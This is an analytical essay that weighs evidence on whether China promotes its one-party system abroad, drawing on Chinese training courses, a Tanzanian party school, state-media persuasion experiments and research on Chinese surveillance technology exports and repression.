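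A reader commenting on the Pekingnology article argues that countries seeking dominance rarely say so. Before they became dominant, Britain, America, Napoleonic France and imperial Japan mostly talked about protecting their trade or resisting someone else's empire, and Japan called its own empire a "co-prosperity sphere". The reader suspects that Chinese officials would use much the same language whether or not China had secret ambitions. Denny Roy of the East-West Center in Honolulu notes in Asia Times that Chinese officials never announce plans for cyberattacks or for imprisoning huge numbers of Uyghurs, though both happen.

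Suppose, for illustration, that a China with limited aims would deny wanting hegemony 95 percent of the time, and an ambitious China 80 percent of the time. Someone who began by giving limited aims a 50 percent chance should, after hearing the denial, raise that to only about 54 percent (0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.80)). Reading thousands more articles would help less than it seems, because they all follow the same Party line and are not independent evidence.

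The point has less force against the export claim, though. A state can pursue hegemony quietly, but it is hard to convert other countries to a political system without telling anyone. Soviet Russia's leaders founded the Communist International in 1919 with the declared aim of promoting revolution abroad. Mao's China publicly backed foreign revolutionaries in the 1960s. American presidents have often said that they want democracy to spread. If Xi wanted other countries to adopt one-party rule, he would need followers there, and he would have to tell them what to do. So the lack of a public call for one-party rule abroad is better evidence of his aims than the lack of a declared bid for hegemony. It doesn't rule out propping up friendly autocrats, which he could do without publicly promoting a political system.

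Another objection would hold even if everything China's leaders say were sincere. In a letter, Ghiselli argues that China's "operational tempo and risk tolerance have risen as its capabilities have grown", even if its goals have stayed the same (passage reproduced in T.wai, 2026). Roy's examples are bases on artificial islands in the South China Sea, regular incursions near islands that Japan controls, and growing military pressure on Taiwan. An unchanged claim can become dangerous as the country making it grows stronger. Neighbours lose little when a poor country claims a stretch of sea, but they can lose their fishing grounds once that country has the world's largest navy.

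Roy also disputes that an inward-looking government must be harmless. He thinks perhaps the crucial reason China entered the Korean War in 1950 was Mao's fear that the new Communist regime would not survive with an American ally on its border. During the Covid-19 pandemic, China punished Australia economically for requesting an investigation into the virus's origin. Roy thinks the danger to most of Asia is that Beijing gains a veto over its neighbours' policies without conquering anyone. That would be a serious loss of independence, though a country could still hold free elections.

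Chan, who co-wrote the article, accepts part of this criticism in a separate account, *The Defensive Aggressor* (2026). Chan maintains that China's core aims have hardly changed since 1949, but says that its tools for pursuing them are expanding and that other countries have reason to worry. For example, after American pressure removed a Hong Kong company from ports at the Panama Canal, Beijing summoned executives of Maersk and MSC, the shipping companies that had temporarily taken over. Chan says that China saw this as securing its trade routes, while everyone else saw coercion. This account brings Chan closer to Ghiselli and Roy on how China behaves, but it doesn't answer Gruffydd-Jones, because Chan still relies largely on how Beijing describes its own motives.

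### Three views of a "world safe for autocracy"

Other specialists put more weight on what China does. Several of them use almost the same phrase to describe its aim, though they mean different things by it. Jessica Chen Weiss says Beijing wants a world in which autocracy can safely exist alongside democracy. Economy says Xi is trying "to make the world safe for authoritarianism". *China's Threat to Global Democracy*, by Michael Beckley and Hal Brands, describes "an aggressive effort to make the world safe for autocracy".

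Weiss thinks China's leaders want to keep the Party safe at home. In a Stanford seminar that APARC covered, she argued that the Party's legitimacy rests on sovereignty, security and development, and that its foreign policy follows from these. The more an issue affects its standing at home, the less the Party can compromise on it, so it is rigid on Taiwan but quite flexible on matters such as UN peacekeeping. Her best evidence that China is not on an ideological crusade is that Beijing has limited its support for Russia in the war in Ukraine, because it fears American sanctions more than it values solidarity with another autocracy. She also notes that China works with governments of every political kind when that suits its interests.

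Beckley and Brands start from the same insecurity and reach a much darker conclusion. They think the Party can't feel safe in a world that democracies lead, because revolutions spread from country to country, as they did in Eastern Europe in 1989 and in the Arab world after 2010. Xi privately told Barack Obama and Joe Biden that he worried about such an uprising in China. Beckley and Brands argue that he therefore has reason to prevent revolts abroad, which makes one at home less likely, and to make democracies look chaotic, so that Chinese citizens are less likely to want democracy. They call this "democracy prevention", a term from the political scientist Jason Brownlee. In one of their examples, Belarus forced down an airliner in 2021 to seize a dissident, and China used its leading position in the UN's aviation agency to shield the Belarusian government from censure.

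Their evidence that the Party fears subversion is strong, because much of it comes from what leaders told colleagues in private. They have weaker evidence that Xi sees "rolling back democracy overseas" as part of his plan to protect his regime. They infer this from his fears and from Chinese conduct, and don't quote him saying so. When China shielded Belarus, it protected an existing dictatorship rather than creating a new one.

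Charles Edel and David Shullman, who both used to work for the American government, argue that China seeks influence and weakens democracy as a result. In their account, China looks for officials, business leaders and media owners who will be useful to it. Such people tend to prefer governments that answer to nobody, and Chinese money and technology help them keep power. China also interferes in other countries' politics to help friendly politicians. Edel and Shullman say it does this to protect its policies and investments, not to overthrow democracies. They write that China is neither stirring up violent revolutions nor telling other countries to adopt one-party rule. But they think this is the wrong test of whether China is harming democracy, because a country can keep its elections while bribery and intimidation make them meaningless.

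These writers mostly agree about what China does. It trains foreign officials, sells surveillance equipment, defends autocrats at the UN and punishes critics abroad. In the CFR podcast, Economy calls this exporting "elements" of an authoritarian system, though not the Communist Party itself. Weiss looks at much the same activity and says China is not exporting its model, because some governments copy it and some buy technology that Chinese firms sell for profit. Economy also says that most of China's methods resemble American programmes for training officials and advising on laws, and that the main difference is what each country promotes.

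Whether China's response to the Houston Rockets counts as exporting its system depends on how the term is defined. In 2019 Daryl Morey, the basketball team's general manager, posted a message supporting the protesters in Hong Kong. Chinese broadcasters dropped NBA games and Chinese companies cut their ties with the team. Economy counts this as forcing others to accept part of China's model. It was certainly coercion, and it punished an American for speaking freely. But China demanded silence about Hong Kong, which did not require any change to America's democratic system of government.

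The three views predict different behaviour towards a stable, friendly democracy far from China. Weiss would expect Beijing to do business with it. Edel and Shullman would expect Beijing to cultivate its politicians and perhaps corrupt some of them. Beckley and Brands would expect Beijing to gain from weakening it even if it never criticised China. Arco Escriche's finding that China accommodated Tunisia's new democratic leaders fits Weiss's view best and is some evidence against Beckley and Brands's. Taiwan doesn't help to decide between them, because China threatens it as lost territory and, on any of the three views, the Party would dislike its success as a Chinese democracy.

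They also differ on whether American restraint would make China less aggressive. Weiss thinks the two countries could agree to stop interfering in each other's societies. If she is right, plans like Amodei's for weakening autocracies from the inside would make Beijing more hostile. Beckley and Brands think a powerful democracy threatens the Party just by existing, in which case promises of restraint would achieve little.

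None of these writers claims that China wants other countries to adopt its system of government, which is the first step of the export claim. Weiss denies it, and Edel and Shullman say that China isn't even advocating one-party rule. Beckley and Brands come closest, because they believe Beijing wants an order in which its form of government is "not just protected but privileged". An advocate of the AI race could build on that, but would still have to explain why a Party that wants to feel safe would take on the work of running other countries.

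The advocate could also reply that all of this concerns China today. Oriana Skylar Mastro, a specialist on the Chinese military, argues in APARC's *Problems with Revisionism* that a state's future intentions are harder to know than its present ones because the state has not formed them yet, and they will depend largely on how its current plans turn out. Even perfect access to Xi's private thoughts would therefore not reveal what he or a successor would do with an overwhelming lead in AI. Liu doubts that the leadership has a secret master plan for 2049, and suspects that China's leaders themselves may not know what kind of power the country will become.

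## Does China teach and advertise its system abroad, and does that work?

The meaning of Xi's speeches is open to dispute, partly because a speech costs nothing, but China also spends money on persuading foreigners. It trains their officials and police officers, it paid for the buildings of a school for African ruling parties, and its state television network broadcasts in seven languages. Foreigners are free to disagree, so this is promotion rather than imposition. But a government with no interest in how other countries govern themselves probably wouldn't do all of this.

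### Courses for foreign officials

Niva Yau, a fellow of the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, obtained 1,691 files from China's commerce ministry. They describe 795 training programmes for foreign officials in 2021 and 2022, nearly all aimed at developing countries, with 21,123 participants. The pandemic had pushed the courses online. Most had 25 places and lasted two or three weeks. Yau's findings appeared in 2024 as the Atlantic Council's *A Global South with Chinese characteristics*, which sorts the programmes into six groups:

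| Yau's group | Share of programmes | Examples of content |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clearly authoritarian | 25% | State control of media, information and population |
| Potentially authoritarian | 10% | Technology that a state could also use to watch its citizens |
| Infrastructure and resource access | 22% | Mining, copper processing, renewable energy |
| Security access | 5% | Satellite imagery, aviation emergencies |
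| Information-operation access | 2% | Mandarin, Chinese culture |
| Others | 35% | Pest control, soybeans, preschool education |

About 200 courses fall into the first group, which explicitly teaches practices that liberal democracies widely regard as direct infringements of personal freedom. The figure depends on Yau's reading of the course descriptions, because Yau did not have the lectures. Some labels also seem to make the courses sound more suspicious than they are. For example, a Mandarin class counts as "information-operation access" because it might one day help Chinese propaganda.

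Yau also found Party doctrine in courses on non-political subjects. Programmes on beekeeping and bamboo forestry begin with a briefing on China's reforms and the principles from the latest plenary session of the Party's leadership. A seminar on port management for Central and Eastern European countries had fifteen topics, at least two or three of which were on subjects such as poverty relief and China's handling of Covid-19. This is fairly mild advertising, since a lecture on poverty relief does not teach officials how to abolish elections.

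To get an idea of what the lecturers said, Yau looked at their other work. Ding Yifan, one of the six instructors on the port course, argued in a 2017 online lecture that multi-party politics would break China apart because it has so many ethnic groups and cultures. A Polish official could accept that argument for one-party rule in China without wanting one-party rule in Poland. But Ding also called electoral systems wasteful and said that people sometimes need strong leaders to show them the way. Those arguments would apply in any country.

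In the most telling file, a Chinese ministry describes an online seminar in June 2021 for presidential advisers and cabinet-level officials from developing countries. AFP's *China promoting authoritarian governance in developing world* (2024) quotes the seminar's stated aims, which included introducing Xi's thought on governance and expanding the international influence of China's governance system. Those aims are hard to reconcile with the conclusion of Kang and his co-authors that China "is not exporting ideology".

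China's foreign ministry told AFP that it would never "impose our own path or system on other countries". Yau had accused China of promoting its system, not imposing it, so the denial doesn't address the charge. Xi's assurance to foreign political parties in 2017 didn't address promotion either.

Yau acknowledges not having studied whether the courses had any effect. They may be worth the money to Beijing even if they persuade nobody, because most require participants to submit a report beforehand on their country's work in the field and its foreign partners. Yau points out that these reports give China a steady supply of intelligence and identify officials who might be helpful later.

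Maria Repnikova, a political scientist at Georgia State University, has studied the courses from the trainees' side, mostly in Ethiopia. In an interview with Weiss (2021), *Does China actively promote its way of governing*, she says the courses defend the Chinese system as legitimate but tend to urge foreign officials to find their own path. Much of the material is technical, and some lectures for civil servants rely on American business school books.

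The Ethiopians came home impressed by China's cities and trains, but many struggled to recall specific lessons. Some adopted Chinese teaching techniques, but Ethiopia's governance academies still took more of their content from the West than from China. One Ethiopian media worker explained the appeal by saying that "it is better to see China than to see nothing", since chances to study in the West are rare.

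Yau and Repnikova disagree less than they seem to, because a course can open with praise for the Party and then spend two weeks on something else. Repnikova's interviews are better evidence of what trainees learned, but they come mainly from one country, Ethiopia, and predate the 2021 seminar for presidential advisers. Ethiopia was already an authoritarian state with a strong ruling party, so its trainees may have had less to learn from China about staying in power than trainees from a young democracy.

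### Police training

China's police academies run separate courses for foreign officers. *China's Foreign Police Training* (Greitens, Kardon and Waltz, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, documents 863 trainings for police and other internal security forces from 138 countries between 2000 and 2025. The annual number rose from 14 in 2010 to 138 in 2019, then collapsed when the pandemic began. Documented trainings have remained well below that peak, although Chinese leaders have pledged since 2022 to train up to 8,000 more officers.

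The shortfall may mean that Chinese police colleges missed their targets, or that they stopped publicising what they do. Greitens and colleagues found some evidence of secrecy. In 2022 an instructor at Xinjiang Police College warned in an article that "anti-China forces" could exploit sensitive course content, and suggested requiring trainees to keep it confidential. The researchers verified 12,024 trainees and estimate that the documented courses trained just over 20,000 in total. In a single speech in 2017, Xi promised to train 20,000 in five years.

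The programme varied across the 138 countries. Australia and Western European countries mostly sent one or two officers to China for a year to learn the language so they could work with Chinese police. Central Asian forces got more training in counter-terrorism than in anything else. A counter-terrorism course for Pakistani police in 2024 covered China's campaign in Xinjiang.

Most of the courses look like ordinary police work. The largest category, with at least 246 courses, was general "capacity building", which could cover almost anything. Another 172 were about crime, and more than half of those dealt with drugs. Only 53, or about 6 percent, were mainly about public order and protecting leaders and governments.

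That 6 percent includes some ugly cases, such as courses for hundreds of members of the Central African Republic's presidential guard, who learned "tactical interrogation" and how to use firearms. It excludes others, such as the sniper and riot control training that Chinese paramilitary police gave Cuba's Black Berets, a unit notorious for suppressing dissent, because the researchers count this as training in tactics.

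Training a dictator's guards helps the dictator survive, but it doesn't necessarily make the country more like China. The clearest attempt to transplant a Chinese practice was in Solomon Islands, a democracy. In 2025 Chinese police officers spent 190 days there, visiting more than 70 communities and 20 schools to promote the "Fengqiao experience", a Mao-era method in which neighbourhoods help police their own members. This method is only one element of the China model, and the islands still hold competitive elections.

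Many governments want this help. The Washington Examiner's *How China has expanded its use of police power abroad* argues that it appeals to governments that dislike the human rights conditions often attached to Western aid. Chinese firms sell surveillance equipment to many of the same governments, and some courses teach police how to use it.

The United States also trains foreign police, including some who work for autocrats. The Ballot's *Study Abroad (bring your own baton)* lists about $11,000 of American training for Turkmenistan's interior ministry in 2019, and $168,811 for police in Vanuatu in 2012, more than Indonesia received that year. We can't tell from these sums which country does more, because the Chinese data count courses and officers, not dollars. But the American examples do show that training an autocrat's police is not by itself evidence of a plan to spread a political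 system. During the Cold War, Washington trained the police of several friendly dictatorships to keep its allies in power, and Congress shut the main programme in 1974 after reports linked it to torture. China may have equally narrow reasons for training presidential guards.

### The school for ruling parties

The strongest evidence that China teaches foreigners how to run a one-party state comes from the Mwalimu Julius Nyerere Leadership School in Tanzania, which China gave $40 million to build. The school opened in 2022 and serves the ruling parties of Tanzania, Mozambique, Namibia, Angola, South Africa and Zimbabwe. All six have governed since independence or, in South Africa, since the end of apartheid.

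Reporters from Axios and the Danish newspaper Politiken visited a training school in Tanzania in 2023. Their investigation, Pulitzer Center's *In Tanzania, Beijing Is Running a Training School for Authoritarianism* (2023), found that Chinese teachers told participants that the ruling party should stand above the government and the courts. Collin Ngujapeua, an official of Namibia's ruling party, said a Chinese instructor had urged participants to settle problems inside the party instead of going to court. He called the fusion of party and government one of the "wonderful lessons" he hoped to apply at home.

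In this case, a Chinese teacher persuaded someone from Namibia, a multi-party democracy, to want a central feature of one-party rule. The Chinese embassy in Washington told Axios that "we don't seek to export our system", which is hard to believe if Ngujapeua described the lesson accurately. But he is a district coordinator and may not have the power to do what he wants. Lufunyo Hussein, a Tanzanian public servant who teaches at the school, also likes fusing party and state, but he says "it's just a menu, a choice" and that Tanzania picks what it wants from different countries.

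*China in the Classroom of an African Cadre School* (Wurl 2026), based partly on five weeks of research in Tanzania in 2023, reports that the African parties thought of the school, asked the Chinese Communist Party for help, and own and administer it. The investigation's headline says instead that Beijing is running the school. By Wurl's account, the parties choose the participants and pay about $700 for each one. They wanted the school because voters were losing interest in their record as liberation movements, and they hoped to revive loyalty among younger members.

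The Chinese Communist Party still has plenty of influence on what people hear there. Its representatives regularly contribute to courses, and Chinese contributors wrote 21 of the 102 articles in the first eight issues of the school's magazine. Some of these articles present Chinese ideas of political order as better suited to Africa than Western multi-party democracy. In May 2026 the school opened a research centre devoted to Xi's thought. But Wurl considers its effect on African policies "not yet fully traceable".

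These parties wanted to hold on to power before they had a Chinese-funded campus. Tanzania's previous president banned opposition rallies years before the school opened. Since it opened, the parties have handled elections differently. In 2024 South Africa's ruling party lost its majority, accepted the result and formed a coalition with its main rival. In October 2025 Tanzania's ruling party declared victory with about 98 percent of the vote while the main opposition leader was in prison on a treason charge. Both parties had access to the same lessons, so domestic politics probably explain the difference better than the school does.

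The United States, Denmark and Germany have trained African parties for decades, starting long before the school existed. In Tanzania, the American-funded International Republican Institute teaches politicians how to hand over power peacefully and accept defeat, while the Chinese-backed school admits only members of ruling parties. The two use similar methods to teach nearly opposite lessons. Decades of Western training did not make Tanzania a secure democracy, which is a reason to doubt that short Chinese courses would turn Namibia into a one-party state. However, ruling parties may learn how to keep power more easily than how to give it up.

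### The 19-country experiment

Chinese state media can reach people who never attend a course in China or Tanzania. Beijing earmarked $6.6 billion for its overseas outlets in 2009 alone. Many Western analysts have called the outlets' work clumsy and dull.

Mattingly, Incerti, Ju and colleagues, in *Chinese State Media Persuades a Global Audience* (2025), tested whether it works. Their article appeared in the *American Journal of Political Science*. A member of the team explains the design in The Diplomat's *China's Authoritarian Pitch Gains Ground Globally* (2024). In 2022 the researchers recruited 6,276 people in 19 countries, among them Kenya, Peru, India, Saudi Arabia and Britain. They examined more than 20,000 real items from Chinese and American government media to find representative messages, and randomly assigned each person to one of four groups:

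- two Chinese videos
- two American videos
- one Chinese and one American video
- two nature videos, to show what people think without any political message

The Chinese political videos showed the system responding to ordinary people's needs, for example through the National People's Congress, China's legislature. The American ones praised civil liberties and diversity. Everyone then said which country's political model they preferred and which country's economic model they preferred.

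*Chinese State Media Abroad*, a summary by Mazzocco (2023) for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that 16 percent of people who saw nature videos preferred the Chinese political model, compared with 54 percent of those who saw two Chinese videos. Preference for the Chinese economic model was 30 percent in the first group and 58 percent in the second. Among people who saw one Chinese and one American video, 32 percent preferred China's political model and 40 percent preferred its economic model. American videos raised support for the American political model by only 8 percentage points.

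The share of people preferring the Chinese model rose from 16 to 54 percent, but most people's opinions may have changed only slightly. In the study, the average respondent went from slightly preferring the American model to slightly preferring the Chinese one. Domino Theory's *Chinese Messaging More Effective Than America's* reports that people answered on a six-point scale. If 38 people in every 100 moved one step, from the weakest preference for America to the weakest preference for China, and everyone else gave the same answer as before, the share preferring China would rise by the full 38 points, while the average answer would move by less than half a step.

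The researchers also conclude that Chinese messages are more persuasive than American ones, but this is uncertain because the American videos had fewer people left to win over. If everyone who didn't prefer China's political model preferred America's, America started with 84 percent. Its videos could gain at most 16 points and gained 8, half of what was available. The Chinese videos could gain up to 84 points and gained 38, slightly less than half. Even in the group that saw one video from each side, equally persuasive videos would have moved more people towards China for the same reason. Mazzocco suggests that America's high starting point may help explain the weak effect of its videos.

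Many respondents also knew very little about China. In the nature-video group, 43 percent believed that China has a democratic political system and 48 percent believed that its citizens have the right to free speech. The Chinese videos made China seem more democratic and more competent, so some viewers who chose "the Chinese model" may have thought they were choosing a kind of democracy. But that can't be the whole explanation, because people who saw videos from both sides came to see China as less democratic and still moved towards its model.

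The experiment measured opinions right after people had watched two videos, so nobody knows how long the effect lasted. Outside an experiment, people can turn off a Chinese government video or never come across it. *Foreign influencer operations* (Incerti, Elkobi and Mattingly, 2026) cites earlier work by Mattingly and others showing that few people choose to watch Chinese state media, and that the people it would persuade most are the least likely to choose it. The effect on the public is probably much smaller than the effect on people who had to watch.

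### What people choose to watch

To make the viewing more realistic, Incerti and colleagues built a copy of the TikTok app and recruited more than 8,500 Americans to use it for four minutes. One fifth had to watch every video, while the rest could skip videos as they would on TikTok. Some feeds included clips from Chinese state media, some included clips by influencers who speak well of China, and some had no political content.

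The influencers' videos improved Americans' opinions of China and of its economy, culture and political system, even when people could skip them. Each extra minute of video raised favourability towards China by about 0.1 on a four-point scale. The clips that worked best showed modern cities, electric cars and new infrastructure.

State media instead lowered opinions of China among people who could skip videos, and it made viewers angrier. The most damaging clips criticised the United States or showed off Chinese power. Favourability fell by a similar amount among people who had to watch every video, but that group was smaller and the drop could have been due to chance.

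This result may differ from that of the 19-country experiment because the earlier study did not include the United States and used different videos. Its videos praised China's political and economic systems, while the TikTok clips included Chinese diplomats attacking American policy. China seems to persuade people when it talks about its own success, but it seems to annoy Americans, at least, when it criticises their country.

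It is also unclear how much of the influencers' work is promotion by Beijing. The researchers classified 204 accounts as pro-China influencers because they often posted about China and portrayed it positively, but that doesn't show that Beijing directs or pays them. Many may have found that videos of Chinese trains earn money. Their videos also appeared fairly rarely on TikTok.

Four minutes of video changed what people said about China, but neither type of video affected whether they signed a petition condemning the Chinese government over Tiananmen, where the army killed protesters in 1989.

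A longer experiment in Taiwan did find an effect on how people planned to vote. Kao (2026), in *How the Pro-Beijing Media Influences Voters*, gave voters an incentive to read political news from the China Times group for two weeks before the 2020 election. The group's owner has large business interests in China, and media scholars and former employees say the group takes editorial instructions from Beijing. Of the participants who had not planned to vote for Han Kuo-yu, the candidate Beijing preferred, 15.9 percent shifted towards him.

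Most of those who moved had no party loyalty or were already friendly to Beijing. Among people hostile to Beijing, the coverage appears to have worsened attitudes towards China. Han lost by 57.1 to 38.6 percent. Kao's experiment is better evidence of real political influence than a survey taken after two videos, but it concerns covert interference on behalf of a candidate. Han wanted better relations with China, but voting for him did not mean supporting one-party rule.

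### From admiration to institutions

A country adopts another's system of government only when it changes its own institutions, so favourable opinions of China are not enough to show that it has exported its system. Trained officials and party leaders are better placed to make such changes than television viewers, but none of the researchers who documented the training measured whether it led to them. Greitens and colleagues describe the effect of police training on recipient countries as "largely unknown", though they think it has already made some authoritarian forces more capable of repression.

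Reviews of the wider research don't fill the gap. Telias (2020) reviewed the literature on whether China promotes autocracy and found little evidence that China changes, or intends to change, how other states organise their politics. The review predates Yau's files and the Tanzanian school, so its conclusion about intentions now looks too confident. Hackenesch and Bader (2026) write in *China's political-party diplomacy in the Global South* that the question has been debated for more than a decade. They think the Party's International Department, which handles relations with foreign parties, may play a significant role, directly or indirectly.

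The closest thing to a statistical test looks at the effects of Chinese money rather than teaching. In about 130 developing countries between 2000 and 2014, Chinese programmes tied to natural resources appear to have weakened horizontal accountability, the checks that institutions such as courts and parliaments place on leaders. Other forms of accountability did not suffer similarly. A leader who receives money with few conditions has less need to satisfy parliament, so Chinese money can damage a country's institutions even if China is not trying to export its own.

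Researchers could use the Carnegie data to test whether police forces that received more Chinese training later became more repressive than similar forces that received less. But a government planning a crackdown may ask for more training, so training and repression could rise together even if the courses changed nothing. Comparing police forces before and after training suddenly stopped everywhere in 2020 would be hard to interpret too, because lockdowns changed policing at the same time.

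The courses could have effects that researchers have missed, because China keeps some of them quiet and national statistics would not show small changes, such as a ruling party placing its own official beside every district governor. But China says it trained more than 200,000 people from developing countries in about 7,000 programmes between 2013 and 2018. If these courses often led governments to adopt one-party rule, someone should by now be able to name a country where this happened, and none of these researchers does.

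Even if the promotion works better than the evidence suggests, faster AI development is an odd response. Yau wants developing countries to have more independent expertise on China and to question officials who return from Chinese courses. The Diplomat article recommends that the United States make its own democracy work better, since Chinese videos succeed by advertising competent government. An American lead in AI would not do either of these things. But it might help counter AI-generated propaganda, which could adapt to each listener, unlike the videos in these experiments.

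## Does Chinese surveillance technology make other governments more repressive?

Governments can buy Chinese surveillance technology even if they learn nothing from Chinese training courses. In 2018 Ugandan police put spyware on the phone of Bobi Wine, a musician who was becoming President Yoweri Museveni's main rival. At their request, engineers from Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, helped them use the spyware, read Wine's encrypted messages and track his movements. Museveni had held power since 1986 and had harassed opponents long before he had Huawei's help, so it is unclear how much difference the technology made. Researchers have since tried to find out by studying many countries.

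### Who buys surveillance AI

Beraja, Kao and colleagues compiled a record of international deals in facial recognition and related technology for *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*. They had to find the deals one by one because trade statistics have no category for AI. They started with 1,300 sources behind a 2019 Carnegie Endowment report, 313 of which described actual deals. Then they searched the websites and press coverage of every company in that report and of 2,878 surveillance AI companies in a financial database. Software picked out likely deals, and research assistants checked them. They found 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, with sellers in 36 countries and buyers in 136.

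China had the most deals, with 250, followed by the United States with 215. Most of the analysis covers only the world's 100 largest economies. In that group, China made 238 deals, selling to 83 countries, and the United States made 211, selling to 57.

The record relies heavily on what companies announce, and American firms may prefer not to announce sales to dictators, so the team repeated its comparisons without the American deals and got similar results. The record also includes sales to private companies, and the team knew the price of only about 5 percent of deals. An entry could be anything from a national police system to security equipment for a bridge.

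In an earlier version, Beraja and colleagues (2023) reported that 44 percent of China's deals were with autocracies and weak democracies, compared with 24 percent of America's. The April 2025 version describes China's deals as "nearly equally split" between those countries and mature democracies, but its table of averages suggests that autocracies and weak democracies account for about 60 percent (an average of 2.2 deals for each of 52 autocracies and weak democracies, and 1.6 for each of 48 mature democracies). China's exact share is therefore uncertain, but America's is about a quarter either way.

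About half the countries in the sample are autocracies or weak democracies. These countries are poorer and generally buy less advanced technology, so an even split in sales between them and mature democracies would not show that China sells without regard to politics. After allowing for this, Beraja and colleagues found that autocracies and weak democracies were 22 percentage points more likely than mature democracies to buy surveillance AI from China. They found no such pattern for the other advanced Chinese technologies in the study or for American surveillance AI. It is unclear from the data whether Chinese products suit these governments better, cost less, or come with hidden subsidies from Beijing.

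The timing of purchases gives a better idea of what the buyers wanted. The team measured unrest using a database of news reports about protests, violence, threats and similar events. When an autocracy or weak democracy had an unusually turbulent year (one standard deviation more unrest), its chance of making a Chinese surveillance deal that year rose by 7 to 10 percentage points. The simplest estimate falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and those that adjust for more factors only just pass it. Still, these governments seem to have wanted tools of control, since their purchases of Chinese weapons also rose in turbulent years, while Chinese construction projects did not. Mature democracies didn't buy more Chinese surveillance AI when they had unrest.

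This is evidence that unrest leads to purchases, but it doesn't show whether the purchases then lead to repression. Among 46 autocracies and weak democracies, the quality of elections declined more between 2005–07 and about 2020 in those that bought more Chinese surveillance AI in years of unrest. But as with police training, the purchases may not have caused the decline, since a ruler frightened by protests may buy cameras and ban an opposition party in the same year. Beraja and colleagues acknowledge that the purchases and the decline may be "joint outcomes" of a move towards tighter control. Imports of American surveillance AI were associated with a decline of similar size, though that estimate is less certain. So even if the technology did cause the decline, the harm may not be specific to Chinese technology.

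The paper also found that only 1 of the 21 heavier buyers later became a consolidated democracy, compared with 5 of the 23 lighter buyers. This difference would have disappeared if two of those five had bought a little more and counted as heavier buyers. The paper suggests that China's technological rise "may enhance and beget more autocracies abroad". It has some evidence that this rise strengthens existing autocracies, but very little that it creates new ones.

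### How to estimate what would have happened anyway

*Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship*, a 2025 article by Carter and Carter in *Perspectives on Politics*, tried to measure what happens after a government gets Chinese equipment. Carter and Carter studied Huawei because AidData, a research project that tracks Chinese development finance, had recorded 153 of its projects in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017, worth about $1.6 billion. Roughly 90 percent of the money went to communications, a category that includes phone and internet networks as well as surveillance equipment.

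Carter and Carter used a version of the synthetic control method, which compares each Huawei customer with a stand-in built from countries that did not get the equipment. Comparing customers directly with other countries would mislead because customers tend to be poorer and more populous. Comparing each customer with its own past would also mislead because digital repression has been rising in much of the world.

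Suppose that country A receives Huawei equipment in 2011, and that countries B and C never do. Each has a censorship score from 0 to 100, where 100 is the most censored:

| | 2005 | 2010 | 2015 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Country A (equipment in 2011) | 45 | 49 | 60 |
| Country B (no equipment) | 40 | 42 | 44 |
| Country C (no equipment) | 60 | 70 | 76 |
| Mix: 75% B and 25% C | 45 | 49 | 52 |

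Neither B nor C alone looks much like A, but a mix of three parts B to one part C matches A's score exactly in 2005 and 2010. If that match had continued without the equipment, A would have scored 52 in 2015. A actually scored 60, so the estimated effect of the equipment is 8 points. Someone who looked only at A would have blamed the equipment for the full 11-point rise since 2010.

The actual calculation covers many countries that signed deals in different years. It uses patterns across the data, instead of one simple set of weights, to estimate what would have happened in each country without the deal. The logic and the weakness are the same. If A's president decided in 2011 to crack down on critics and bought the equipment for that purpose, the mix of B and C would not reflect that decision, and the method would attribute all of the decision's effects to the equipment.

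### What changed after Huawei deals

The study used four measures of digital repression, all based on experts' ratings of each country. The table gives the estimated increase in autocracies as a percentage of the gap between the average autocracy and the average democracy:

| Measure | Average after the deal | Ten years after the deal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blocking political websites | 20–25% | nearly 25% |
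| Shutting down the internet | 20–25% | about 35% |
| Monitoring social media | 20–25% | nearly 20% |
| Arresting people for online content | about 10% | about 11% |

On a scale where the average democracy scores 0 for blocking websites and the average autocracy scores 100, a Huawei deal would raise a typical autocracy's score to between 120 and 125. That is a substantial increase from a single supplier, but much smaller than the existing gap between democracies and autocracies.

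In democracies, Carter and Carter found no clear or consistent increase in repression. The average effects were tiny, and shutdowns and arrests may have fallen slightly. They think courts, journalists and civil society restrain governments there. Costa Rica, a stable democracy, was the fourth-largest recipient of Huawei projects in their data. When its president quietly set up a unit that collected citizens' confidential data, prosecutors raided the presidential offices, senior officials resigned and the president closed the unit.

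Several details make the result for autocracies more believable. The effects mostly appeared a year or two after the deal, as expected if equipment takes time to install. Larger deals generally had larger effects. More broadband or telephone connections did not bring more repression, so the explanation isn't simply that repressive governments censor more when more people are online.

The supporting tests are less consistent than the article suggests. Carter and Carter's *Online Appendix* (2024) repeats the analysis with another common statistical method. The increases in blocking, shutdowns and arrests in autocracies mostly remain but are smaller, and the increase in social media monitoring disappears. Carter and Carter prefer their main method, with some reason, but the monitoring result deserves less confidence than the others.

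The experts who rated the countries might have seen a lot of Chinese activity somewhere and assumed that repression had gone up. Another test checks for this by looking at whether other kinds of Chinese involvement had the same apparent effect. The article reports no evidence that they did. But in the appendix, large amounts of Chinese official finance are associated with more monitoring and more arrests in autocracies, and large amounts of development aid are associated with more shutdowns. Either the experts were partly guessing or Chinese money helps repressive governments in ways unrelated to Huawei.

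The reassuring result for democracies also depends on which countries count as democracies. Under a looser definition that includes some weaker ones, the increase in monitoring was as large as the main estimate for autocracies. Democracies with weak courts or harassed journalists also seem to be at greater risk. In Zambia, security forces under President Edward Lungu used Huawei technology to intercept journalists' messages and locate them, with help from Huawei employees. Lungu lost the 2021 election and left office, so the surveillance didn't turn Zambia into a dictatorship, but it was a serious abuse in a country that still had competitive elections.

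The shutdown result is the hardest to explain. *When it Comes to Digital Authoritarianism, China is a Challenge* (Feldstein 2020) says that China has no discernible global role in internet shutdowns, because governments order them on their own. A minister can tell the phone companies to switch off their networks. Carter and Carter point to devices in Huawei networks that inspect internet traffic and can block parts of it. Researchers have found these devices in 72 countries and evidence of their use for censorship in at least 18. The devices may make shutdowns easier to carry out. But governments that bought from Huawei may already have been growing more willing to order shutdowns. The study controls for protests, coups and elections, but it cannot observe that change in willingness.

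Its record of deals is also incomplete. Huawei pledged about $800 million to Ethiopia's telephone network in the early 2010s, which is half the worldwide total in the data, yet Ethiopia ranks only ninth among recipients there. Carter and Carter argue that missing deals make their estimates too low, because some countries in the comparison group had bought Huawei equipment. That is probably right if the missing deals had similar effects to the recorded ones.

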